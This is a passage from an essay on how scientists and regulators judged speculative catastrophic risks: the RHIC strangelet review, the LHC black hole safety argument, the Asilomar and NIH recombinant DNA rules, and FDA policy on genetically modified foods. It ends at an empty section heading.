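The committee rewrote its report after Kent's criticisms. The revised version, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999, last amended in July 2000), no longer contains the comfortable margin or the statement of certainty. The committee now wrote that it did "not attempt to decide" what the acceptable limit should be.

The committee also admitted that neither astronomical argument ruled out one kind of strangelet. It would emerge only from the centre of a head-on collision, and would last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but less than the millions of years a star takes to form. It would shatter on the Moon and decay harmlessly in space, but at RHIC it would have time to stop and start growing. The committee thought this scenario highly contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit"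 on the danger.

Its answer was that theory alone was enough. "We do not consider these empirical analyses central to the argument for safety", the committee wrote. One of its calculations shows why it was so confident. In a standard model, a strangelet forms when particles from the collision happen to stick together. Each additional baryon, a particle such as a proton or neutron, multiplies the probability by about 0.02, and each strange quark multiplies it by about 0.2. The committee's example of a dangerous strangelet has 20 baryons and 22 strange quarks. Since a pair of baryons forms in nearly every collision, the chance of getting the rest is

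0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

per collision, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's planned life. The committee called even this a generous overestimate, because it assumes that the clump always turns into strange matter.

If the model holds, no Moon argument is needed. But physicists had fitted the model to ordinary small nuclei, and nobody had seen a strangelet. The committee argued that several independent theoretical arguments would all have to fail at once. That claim seems too strong, because the arguments about stability and charge both came from approximate calculations with the same theory of quarks. The committee acknowledged that such calculations could not reliably settle whether strange matter is stable.

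Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, observed that the committee had changed its argument "considerably", but said his objections did not apply to the theoretical arguments. Elsewhere he wrote that relying on theory might be defensible but was "not the case that was originally made and publicised". That criticism is slightly unfair, because the first version had also claimed that theory alone could exclude the danger. But it had presented the Moon and the stars as a second, separate guarantee, which the committee then weakened without changing its recommendation. Neither version gives a reason to delay the collider.

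Kent considered the revision an adequate scientific response but objected to what followed. As he understood it, the government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original arguments, although the August approval shows that at least one formal step came before the report. He knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or to tell the press and public that the case had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the unamended first version. Brookhaven National Laboratory's web page *Black Holes at RHIC?*, still online in August 2026, offers "the committee report" without mentioning the revision.

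### Is 1 in 50 million small enough?

Nobody at Brookhaven or CERN had settled beforehand how small a chance of destroying the Earth would be acceptable. Kent proposed to start by multiplying the bound by the number of people who would die:

expected deaths = p × N

The world's population was about 6 billion, so Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest usable Moon bound in the revised report, 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000. In the first version it would have allowed 600,000.

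Kent did not think any government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 bystanders. He argued that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone, which has the same expected death toll, should be no more acceptable, because the usual principles of risk analysis treat a small chance of an enormous loss as at least as bad as a certain loss of the same average size. Existing policy implied a far lower limit. British guidelines for nuclear waste tolerated at most about a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an event that would typically kill around five people. The equivalent limit for an event that would kill everyone is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or about 10⁻²² if future generations are counted.

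Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel and was one of Dar's coauthors, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. He would have been right if Kent had been predicting 120 deaths, but Kent was asking only whether the bound was enough by itself to justify the experiment. Kent thought the real risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct.

A better objection is that the calculation leaves out the benefits of the research. Kent accepted that the benefits might justify some risk, but a risk that needs benefits to justify it is not negligible, and the public had heard that the risk was negligible. Others at the two laboratories discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial danger would be acceptable if it were smaller than the natural danger of extinction from an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹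 a year narrowly fails this test. It would easily have met Compton's reported threshold of three in a million, although the weakest Moon bound would not. Because these thresholds differ so much, an institution that chooses one after seeing the result can usually find one that its project passes.

### CERN's answer to the slow black hole

By 2008 CERN was preparing a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and public concern had moved to black holes. The LHC might make them if gravity is stronger at short distances. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate immediately by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this. As Ord and colleagues note, some had proposed using colliders to test whether black holes evaporate, so critics asked how CERN could rely on evaporation for safety.

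The cosmic-ray argument was not enough to rule out danger from black holes, for the same reason that the Moon argument had not been enough for strangelets. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth at almost the speed of light, but one made by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

CERN's safety review of 2008 drew on a long study by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. Their argument has three layers, each of which assumes that the one before has failed:

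- Several different physical theories imply that small black holes decay quickly.
- Suppose they don't decay. A cosmic-ray black hole with an electric charge would drag on the matter around it and stop inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival already counts against dangerous charged ones. The slow-moving objection works only if black holes can lose their charge, and the physics that would let them do so also suggests that they would evaporate.
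- Suppose they are stable and neutral after all. In some theories with extra dimensions, a black hole would then need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it. In the theories where it could work faster, it would also quickly consume white dwarfs and neutron stars. These are the remains of dead stars, dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, and cosmic rays hit them constantly. Astronomers observe many that are far too old for this to have happened.

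This is a better argument than Brookhaven's because it deals directly with the strongest objection. Giddings and Mangano looked for natural objects that could catch a fast black hole, calculated how quickly it would grow inside them, and checked the result against observed stars. The Brookhaven committee's two astronomical arguments did not rule out one possible kind of strangelet.

The review process improved less than the argument did. Mangano was also one of the five people who wrote CERN's review, most of whom worked at CERN. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which is as unqualified as anything in the Brookhaven report. A reader who judged the two by tone alone could easily miss how much stronger the later argument was.

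### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Ord and colleagues admired the layered argument but did not think it should be the last word on the LHC. When a report gives the probability of a catastrophe, they pointed out, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A be the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

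Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The reader's estimate should therefore be about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

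A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals faced the scrutiny that top journals do. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in Dar's supernova argument. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. They distinguished mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

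The hardest quantity to estimate is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, this probability would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a probability that low without a specific argument. Yet most flaws in a safety argument don't make the machine dangerous. The Brookhaven committee's mistaken black hole figure didn't, and neither did the omission of observer selection effects that Tegmark and Bostrom corrected. The formula shows that a reader should not take one in a billion at face value, but it doesn't provide a replacement figure.

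Additional arguments can reduce the risk from error. If a second argument is independent of the first and also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, the contribution from error then drops from one in a million to one in a billion. The layers in Giddings and Mangano's study share some physics, so they are not fully independent and the real gain is smaller. Ord and colleagues also recommended that other people repeat the calculations and that the assessors trade criticism with a red team like the one Ord later proposed for Los Alamos.

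### Inquiry or public relations?

Also in 2008, Yudkowsky classed LA-602 as an inquiry and the Brookhaven review as public relations. Kent had already come close to this view, writing that when scientists call a risk of global catastrophe fairly low without comparing it to any existing threshold, people may reasonably see "public relations exercises, intended to support a prejudged conclusion". He credited Calogero's *Might a laboratory experiment now being planned destroy planet Earth* (2001) with the point that such exercises damage the credibility of all scientists on questions of risk.

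The way Brookhaven set up the review supports the charge. The director announced the answer before the committee reported and asked for arguments about safety, and both versions of the report made the same recommendation on different grounds. The committee's conduct gives the charge less support. Its members published the calculations that let Kent find the error, described the worst-case model under which their own Moon argument fails, and thanked Kent in the revised version. They also listed several ways in which a growing strangelet might stop harmlessly, but refused to count most of them as evidence of safety because they could not model them. The verdict was probably never in doubt, but much of the work was real inquiry. The contrast with LA-602 also favors LA-602 less than it seems to, because that report dates from after the test.

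Wilczek's experience supports Yudkowsky's view that candour depends on secrecy. He wrote one honest sentence about strangelets in a letter meant to reassure, and it started an international scare. Any public body that saw this would learn to leave such sentences out.

The commenter who replied that military funding was never at risk offers a different explanation, that what matters is whether the authors could lose their project by admitting something. If publicity is the problem, the frank version of a review has to stay confidential. But if the problem is the threat to the project, people who don't depend on the project should do the review, and they can publish it. Kent wanted this second remedy, with limits agreed well in advance and debates that include experts who have no stake in the experiment.

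The Brookhaven revision is evidence against the strict form of Yudkowsky's view. The committee made its most candid admission, that no purely empirical limit was fully satisfactory, in a public paper. It did so because Kent, an outsider, had been able to read the first version and object. A secret review might have been franker from the start, but Kent could not have corrected it.

### What RHIC's quiet run adds

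RHIC began operating in 2000 and finished its last run in February 2026 without causing a catastrophe. This is consistent with the committee's conclusion and would have surprised anyone who thought a disaster likely, but it does little to settle the dispute about small risks. If the chance of catastrophe over those years had been 1 in 10,000, a safe outcome would still have been 99.99% likely, compared with 100% if the machine was harmless. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.0001, and the evidence is weaker than that because nobody would have survived to record a catastrophe.

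RHIC's quiet quarter century does not completely exclude a disaster that has already begun, either, because a slow one could have had no visible effect so far. Dar and colleagues also considered a strangelet that takes up to billions of years to consume the planet, and Kent put their bound on the risk of such a slow disaster at 2 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times weaker than the one for a fast disaster. Theory gives every reason to think that RHIC never made such a strangelet.

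## Recombinant DNA from the 1974 pause to the relaxed guidelines

Brookhaven's physicists could calculate how unlikely a strangelet was, but the biologists who learned to move genes between species in the early 1970s had no comparable theory to predict what the new organisms would do. In 1974 several leading researchers asked the field to stop certain experiments, although nobody had been hurt. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, later issued strict rules and then steadily loosened them.

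Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have spliced together from different sources. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the usual method. Besides its chromosome, a bacterium may carry small loops of DNA called *plasmids*. An enzyme cuts open a plasmid and cuts up the DNA of another cell, perhaps from a fly, a frog or a person. A piece of that DNA joins the open plasmid, and the researcher puts the enlarged loop into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. The foreign DNA usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's total DNA.

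Much of the worry arose because researchers mostly used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria there, some of which cause disease. An escaped *E. coli* might carry genes for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from a cancer-causing virus.

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, met this objection in 1971 when he was planning to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to protest, and that Berg put off placing the hybrid in *E. coli*. Donald Fredrickson later issued the rules as NIH director, so his account is well informed, but he had a stake in the subject.

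In January 1973 Berg organised a meeting on tumour viruses at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be "a small price" for controlling cancer. James Watson replied that the dead could easily be people with no part in the research. The exchange came close to a debate about an acceptance threshold, but the scientists did not set one in their 1974 letter or 1975 conference statement.

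### The Berg letter

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. The audience voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues (1974) signed a letter to Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might mean abandoning worthwhile experiments.

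The scientists who called for the 1974 pause treated an unknown risk as a danger, to their own disadvantage. Boyer and Cohen both signed, although Stanford applied for a patent on their technique that November. Berg had a reason to hurry. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was "really shocked" to learn that some scientists requesting plasmids planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed".

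The signers proposed that the pause last until researchers had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Seven months later, the field ended the pause on the basis of the second condition, while the hazards were still largely unmeasured.

### What the Asilomar conference could decide

About 150 scientists returned to Asilomar in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described their task as deciding whether to end the pause and, if so, how to do the work with minimal risk. This left open the option of continuing the pause. But Berg had chosen the final guest list, and most of the guests were molecular biologists who wanted to use the technique. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted the absence of ecologists.

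The guests also knew surprisingly little about infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the panel on plasmids for a show of hands from those who had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. The members sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little experience. Yet they proposed the most elaborate restrictions of the conference, while Anderson thought the alarm was overdone.

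At least one cautious dissenter changed the result. A panel on animal viruses proposed allowing most experiments under existing rules for moderately dangerous tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, dissented alone in a minority report, arguing that researchers should wait for host bacteria and carrier DNA designed not to survive outside the laboratory. A day later the panel unanimously endorsed this kind of biological safeguard alongside physical ones. The conference statement came close to Lewis's position, but made an exception for well-characterised pieces of viral DNA that seemed unlikely to cause cancer.

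Other pressures pushed the scientists toward agreement. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them at the start that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. On the last evening, lawyers described negligence suits and suggested that even the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite. The next morning, with a noon deadline, they voted to resume work "with appropriate safeguards" and then approved the organisers' draft, with four or five hands raised against it. Watson, one of the opponents, had earlier called for ending the pause without the restrictions the plasmid panel wanted.

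The conference was much less open about which questions it would consider. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) says the three panels were asked to identify biological hazards and gather evidence about them. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed it. Their summary statement also doesn't mention biological weapons, although the treaty banning them came into effect a month later, as Imperiale and Casadevall point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025). *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025) finds that the public often saw the research as a step toward engineering human beings, a concern that laboratory containment could not address.

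Within its narrow subject, the summary statement is unusually candid. It describes its risk ratings as interim and expected to be revised "upward or downward". It lists what was not known, including how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory and whether foreign DNA would help them do so. It also rules out some experiments for the time being, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Scientists who only wanted permission to resume work would have had little need to write all this.

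### The NIH guidelines

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules. Full guidelines followed in mid-1976. They combined physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which makes them unlikely to survive if they get out. Talbot describes the levels of containment as follows.

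| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with glove ports, and further barriers around them |
| EK1 | The laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12, with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the DNA |
| EK2 and EK3 | K-12 that scientists have disabled further, with survival data for NIH to approve |

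A disabled strain might need nutrients that are scarce in nature, or die in sunlight or bile. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical and a biological containment level and banned some experiments altogether. The Asilomar scheme that preceded them required stricter containment for monkey DNA than for frog DNA because monkey DNA was more likely to conceal a virus that could infect people. This was a conservative assumption, though Fredrickson concedes that the Asilomar panel on animal DNA had assigned containment levels arbitrarily.

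The researchers were still largely regulating themselves. NIH was both paying for the research and writing its rules, and its advisory committee began with 14 members, all scientists. NIH added two lay members in 1976, then expanded the committee to 25 in 1978 and reserved at least six places for people who knew about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate, so private companies followed the rules only if they chose to or local law required it.

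In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a board of seven people, including a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions.

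The board had no experiments to protect, and it could have recommended extending the halt. Its agreement is therefore better evidence for the NIH guidelines than the approval of the scientists who wrote them, although the board depended on experts to explain the hazards.

### The Falmouth workshop

In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider K-12, the *E. coli* strain used in most of the experiments. The proceedings appeared in the Journal of Infectious Diseases as *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*, a title that limits the question to that strain. The workshop included the specialists in gut infections whose absence Anderson had noticed at Asilomar.

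Sherwood Gorbach, the infectious disease physician who chaired the workshop, summarised it in a letter to Fredrickson that July. He reported unanimous agreement that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. This agreement covered only epidemics. A strain that made a toxin might still poison a technician who swallowed it, without spreading to anyone else. K-12 might also pass its new gene to a hardier gut bacterium before dying. The participants discussed such transfers, but their unanimous finding did not rule them out.

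Susan Wright, a historian of science, and Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar who served on the NIH committee, argued that officials and scientists turned this narrow finding into a general assurance of safety. Wright's book *Molecular Politics* treats the Falmouth meeting, and others at Bethesda and Ascot, as part of "defusing the controversy". On this account, the organisers narrowed the question to whether one weak strain could cause an epidemic, which was probably the easiest danger to dismiss. Risks to laboratory workers and the use of other organisms received less attention, and the summary circulated much more widely than the discussion behind it.

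Talbot's own article supports part of the charge. It describes the Falmouth consensus as "a harmless organism and cannot be converted into a pathogen" in reference to K-12, which omits the word "epidemic" and makes the claim much broader. The timing also looks bad for NIH. Its committee began drafting looser rules in spring 1977, before the workshop, and NIH published the proposals that September. The Falmouth proceedings did not appear until May 1978, so for months anyone who had not attended had to rely largely on the summary.

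The evidence that K-12 was safe was strong, and not all of it came from people who wanted the strain declared safe. K-12 came from a Stanford patient in the 1920s and had spent half a century adapting to the laboratory. It lacked traits that allow other E. coli strains to thrive in the gut. Researchers had used older genetic methods to try to make it as dangerous as its disease-causing relatives, and failed. In one test, scientists gave a specially disabled version to rats and mice raised without gut bacteria, and it failed to establish itself even without competitors.

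The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* (1977) also made a broader argument from evolution, that a successful organism needs a balanced set of genes. A bacterium that spends energy on a frog protein it cannot use should lose out to one that doesn't. This argument makes accidental success unlikely, but is less reassuring about a gene for antibiotic resistance, which helps a bacterium whenever a patient takes the drug.

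Roy Curtiss's change of mind is also good evidence. In 1974 Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions than Berg's group had proposed. He later developed disabled strains. According to the National Library of Medicine, he came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and called for looser rules.

Before changing the rules, NIH followed the Falmouth meeting with scientific meetings on viruses and plant diseases, published its reasons for accepting or rejecting suggestions, and sent the proposal to more than 2,500 people. It received 170 responses and held a public hearing. The revised guidelines of December 1978 generally required less containment and exempted the experiments that NIH considered least hazardous. They also required each institution's safety committee to include at least two outsiders representing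 the local community.

Wright and Krimsky seem right about the summary, and NIH seems right about K-12. The workshop investigated its question fairly, but that question left out some of the public's concerns. Its answer became reassurance when people repeated it without stating its limits.

### A mouse virus inside a bacterium

In 1974 Berg's group asked for experiments to measure the hazards, and listed this first among the proposed advisory committee's duties. NIH did not propose a formal programme to assess the risks until April 1979, four months after the first major relaxation of the guidelines. But it had already supported one direct test by the NIH virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, who published the main results with their colleagues in Science in 1979.

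The team chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in rodents. They inserted the virus's complete DNA into K-12, then fed the live bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. Antibodies against polyoma in a mouse's blood would show that the virus had escaped from the bacteria and infected the animal, and therefore that a common laboratory bacterium could deliver a tumour virus to a mammal. The test was close to a worst case, because the bacteria carried every viral gene and mice are the virus's natural host.

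Mice that received living bacteria with the viral DNA in a plasmid did not become infected. Purified plasmids containing a single copy of that DNA were not infectious either, although the viral DNA became infectious again once the team cut it out of the plasmid. In a second set of experiments, the team used lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, to carry the DNA. Lambda with one copy of the polyoma DNA caused no infection, but lambda with two copies joined end to end could infect mice when injected. A complete viral loop can break free from a double copy, but this lambda was still many orders of magnitude less infectious than polyoma itself.

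Supporters of looser rules compared these results with the risk from the ordinary virus. For a laboratory that already handled polyoma, putting its DNA into K-12 made it far less dangerous. Critics replied that polyoma does not travel inside bacteria or their viruses in nature, so even a weak infection revealed a new route. That December, Rosenberg and Simon questioned in Nature whether the experiments had covered all the risks, and a member of the NIH committee wrote to Fredrickson that the results pointed toward danger.

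The first comparison is reasonable for a researcher choosing between two ways of studying polyoma, and the second for a neighbour who would otherwise face no exposure. The two sides had evidently not agreed beforehand how much infectivity would be too much, so each could cite the same figures in its favour. Still, the experiment is among the clearest cases of open inquiry in the affair, because the mice could have become infected and the team published the result that helped its critics.

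The committee member who wrote to Fredrickson had other objections to the broad exemption for K-12 that the committee had approved in September 1979. Tests in people had found that supposedly disabled strains survived better than their designers predicted, a problem that Curtiss himself had reported to NIH. Nobody had properly tested whether these strains passed genes to the anaerobes, the bacteria that dominate the human gut. Some of the questions raised at Falmouth were therefore still open while the rules were loosening, although none of this showed that K-12 could cause an epidemic.

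NIH continued to revise the guidelines about every three months, exempting more kinds of experiment and reducing the need for prior approval.

### Fifty years of evidence

The judgment that K-12 experiments carry little danger has held up well. In 1981, the US Office of Technology Assessment found the early fears of dangerous escaped microbes ill-founded, but declined to call the techniques "totally without risk", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*. In 1983, Talbot reported that researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. No epidemic from a recombinant K-12 strain has come to light since.

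This record is far more informative than RHIC's safe operation, because a harmful bacterium would normally leave people alive to report it. Suppose each of *n* clones has an independent chance *p* of causing noticeable harm. The chance of seeing no harm at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls below 5% once *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. A million harmless clones would therefore give a risk bound of about three in a million per clone. The true bound is less certain, since many clones were similar, many stayed behind strict containment, and a mild illness might have escaped notice. The record also says little about organisms that nobody had made yet.

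In 2001 Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for pest control reported that adding a single mouse gene to mousepox virus had made it able to kill even some vaccinated mice. The experiment showed how badly a general slogan that recombinant DNA was harmless could mislead, though it did not contradict anything the Falmouth participants had agreed about K-12. Planting engineered crops in open fields also raised questions that a study of weakened laboratory bacteria could not settle.

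Fredrickson argued that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of accidents or by the technique's enormous benefits, because the participants knew about neither. This seems right for judging the process, which the 2025 anniversary studies also mostly examine. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientists' body, helped shape guidelines in both Europe and the United States, so self-regulation was not just American.

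In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) examines local rules around Boston, where the Cambridge board had worked, and concludes that they enabled the modern biotechnology industry to operate there and did not hinder research. Companies that want to begin work may therefore have good reason to accept outside scrutiny, since permission from people with no stake in the result can be more useful to them than their own assurance that the work is safe.

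## Safety reviews and trials of genetically modified crops

The rules that followed Asilomar kept engineered organisms inside laboratories. By the late 1980s companies wanted to plant engineered crops in open fields and sell them as food, and governments had to decide how much proof of safety to require. The United States presumed that the new foods were safe unless something about a particular crop suggested otherwise. Britain ran a large field experiment before deciding. Later, when a French team reported that a modified maize harmed rats, the European Union paid for a bigger study to test the claim.

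### The presumption of safety

Under US law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could treat a modified crop as a food additive or as a whole food. Before selling a new additive, such as a preservative, a company must demonstrate with "reasonable certainty" that it will do no harm. A grower needs no permission to sell a new variety of apple, but the FDA can act against an added substance in a food if there is a "reasonable possibility" of injury. The additive rule therefore keeps a food off the market while a safety question remains unanswered, whereas the whole-food rule usually leaves it on sale until somebody finds evidence of harm.

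The FDA mostly chose the whole-food rule in its *Statement of Policy* (1992). Unless an added substance differed significantly from those already in food, the agency presumed that modified foods were "generally recognized as safe", a legal category that also covers salt and vinegar. Developers could make that judgment themselves. The FDA encouraged but did not require them to consult it first.

The agency linked its guidance to *substantial equivalence*, a concept that experts at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) were then working out. A developer compares the modified plant with its conventional counterpart, checking known toxins and allergens, important nutrients and whatever the new gene produces. If the two differ only in the intended change, and that change is harmless, regulators treat the new food as being as safe as the old one. For a modified potato,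 a developer might grow the parent variety under the same conditions and measure solanine, a natural poison, in both.

Pelletier (2005), in *Science, Law, and Politics in the Food and Drug Administration's Genetically Engineered Foods Policy*, pointed out that the concept did not specify how large a difference would matter or how much statistical power a comparison needed. It also did not specify whether to compare the new plant with its parent or with the whole range of existing varieties. Without an acceptance threshold or a minimum statistical power, a developer who tested only a few samples could easily find no significant difference.

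An individual crop could still fail, because some branches of the FDA's flow charts ended in "new variety not acceptable". The agency also made some conservative assumptions. If a gene came from a food that often causes allergies, and nobody knew which protein was responsible, the FDA advised developers to assume that they had transferred the allergen. The hazard arose in the 1990s, when the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred put a Brazil nut gene into a soybean to make it more nutritious as animal feed. Scientists tested serum from nine people allergic to Brazil nuts and found that antibodies from eight of them bound to the new protein, and the company abandoned the soybean.

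The question of whether genetic modification needed its own rules was much less open. Marden finds in *Risk and Regulation* that successive White House administrations since the 1980s had shaped federal policy to presume low risk. Burros (1999) reports in *Documents Show Officials Disagreed on Altered Food* that Vice President Dan Quayle presented the policy as a way to streamline regulation and said that the United States led the world in biotechnology and meant "to keep it that way". The FDA staff who drafted the policy therefore had little freedom to conclude that modified foods should need approval before sale.

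### Doubts in the draft

In 1998 the Alliance for Bio-Integrity, a group founded by the lawyer Steven Druker, sued the FDA and obtained its internal files. The files included memos in which several staff members had criticised drafts of the policy.

Linda Kahl, a compliance officer, wrote that genetic engineering and traditional breeding were different processes and that "according to the technical experts in the agency, they lead to different risks". She noted that nobody had data on the relative size of these risks, and that "for all we know" those of genetic engineering might be lower. In another memo, which Bohemian's *Bioengineered Foods* quotes, she complained that the agency was trying to "fit a square peg into a round hole". Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, found the draft "very pro-industry, especially in the area of unintended effects". The head of a toxicology group warned that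 modified plants could contain high levels of toxins. According to a press report reproduced by IATP, a farm policy institute, Pribyl and several others accepted that the unintended effects might be no more dangerous than those of ordinary breeding, but they wanted them evaluated.

Some of these doubts remained in the published policy. The FDA explained that inserted DNA lands semi-randomly in a chromosome and may disrupt the plant's own genes. It warned that developers might not notice a rise in natural toxins without specific tests, and admitted that it knew of no practical way to predict whether a new protein would cause allergies. But it paired most warnings about unexpected changes with a reassurance, usually that traditional breeding had the same problem and that breeders had always weeded out bad plants.

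The FDA dropped Kahl's main point, that the risks were different and unmeasured. It wrote instead that it was "not aware of any information" showing that modified foods, as a class, differed from others in a meaningful or uniform way or raised greater safety concerns. That may have been literally true, but few people had looked. Pelletier (2005), in *Food Safety and Consumer Choice Policy*, cites a literature search from 2000 that found 101 papers on the subject, of which only eight reported original experiments. An agency's lack of awareness of a difference is very weak evidence that none exists, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, if the agency would be unaware either way.

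Pelletier also found that the policy treated farm animals and people inconsistently. The FDA warned that a small change in maize could matter a great deal to farm animals, because field corn makes up 50 to 75% of most domestic animals' diet. The policy did not consider people in developing countries, most of whom get a similar share of their calories from a single staple, and who often received American maize as food aid. Pelletier was not a neutral critic, as he disclosed that he had suspected a misuse of science since he first read the policy. He quoted it at length, which lets readers check his account.

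James Maryanski, the FDA's biotechnology coordinator, told Burros that the agency had asked for the staff comments and had taken them into account. Inviting criticism from its own scientists makes an agency more open. Kahl also helped Maryanski and Flamm write *FDA's Policy on Foods Derived From New Plant Varieties*, the agency's public explanation of the policy. But the public had no way of knowing in 1992 that FDA experts had disagreed with the policy, and found out seven years later only because of a lawsuit.

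### What the judge decided

In *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala* (2000), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled for the FDA on every count. She held that the agency had created only a presumption, which it could set aside for any particular crop, so it had not needed to hold a formal public consultation or assess the environmental effects.

On safety, the judge had to decide only whether the FDA's presumption was "arbitrary and capricious", and courts defer to agencies most readily on scientific questions. By the FDA's own standard, a severe conflict among experts rules out a finding that a food is generally recognised as safe, and Druker's group offered evidence of such a conflict. But the judge could consider only the material the FDA had when it made its decision, which excluded the statements of the group's outside experts. She accepted that this material included the memos, but held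 that the views of lower-level officials did not invalidate the agency's decision. The ruling therefore established that the FDA had acted lawfully, but it is weak evidence about whether the foods were safe or whether Kahl and Pribyl were right.

The FDA's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001), which followed three public meetings and more than 35,000 written comments, proposed requiring developers to notify the agency at least 120 days before selling a modified food. The agency now acknowledged that the wider choice of genes made foods more likely to contain significantly different substances. It also restated its presumption of safety, so Pelletier overstates the change in describing it as overturning the principles of 1992. The FDA never finalized the proposal, and its *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information* still describes consultation as voluntary.

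The voluntary system left gaps in the evidence. *Plugging the holes in biotech food safety*, by the American consumer group CSPI, examined 14 company submissions and found that Monsanto, Ciba-Geigy and Dow AgroSciences had each declined to give the FDA data it requested about insect-resistant maize. CSPI still judged that the modified crops then on the market appeared safe. Brackett (2005), testifying for the FDA, reached the same conclusion after the agency reviewed data on more than 60 products.

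### The dispute over substantial equivalence

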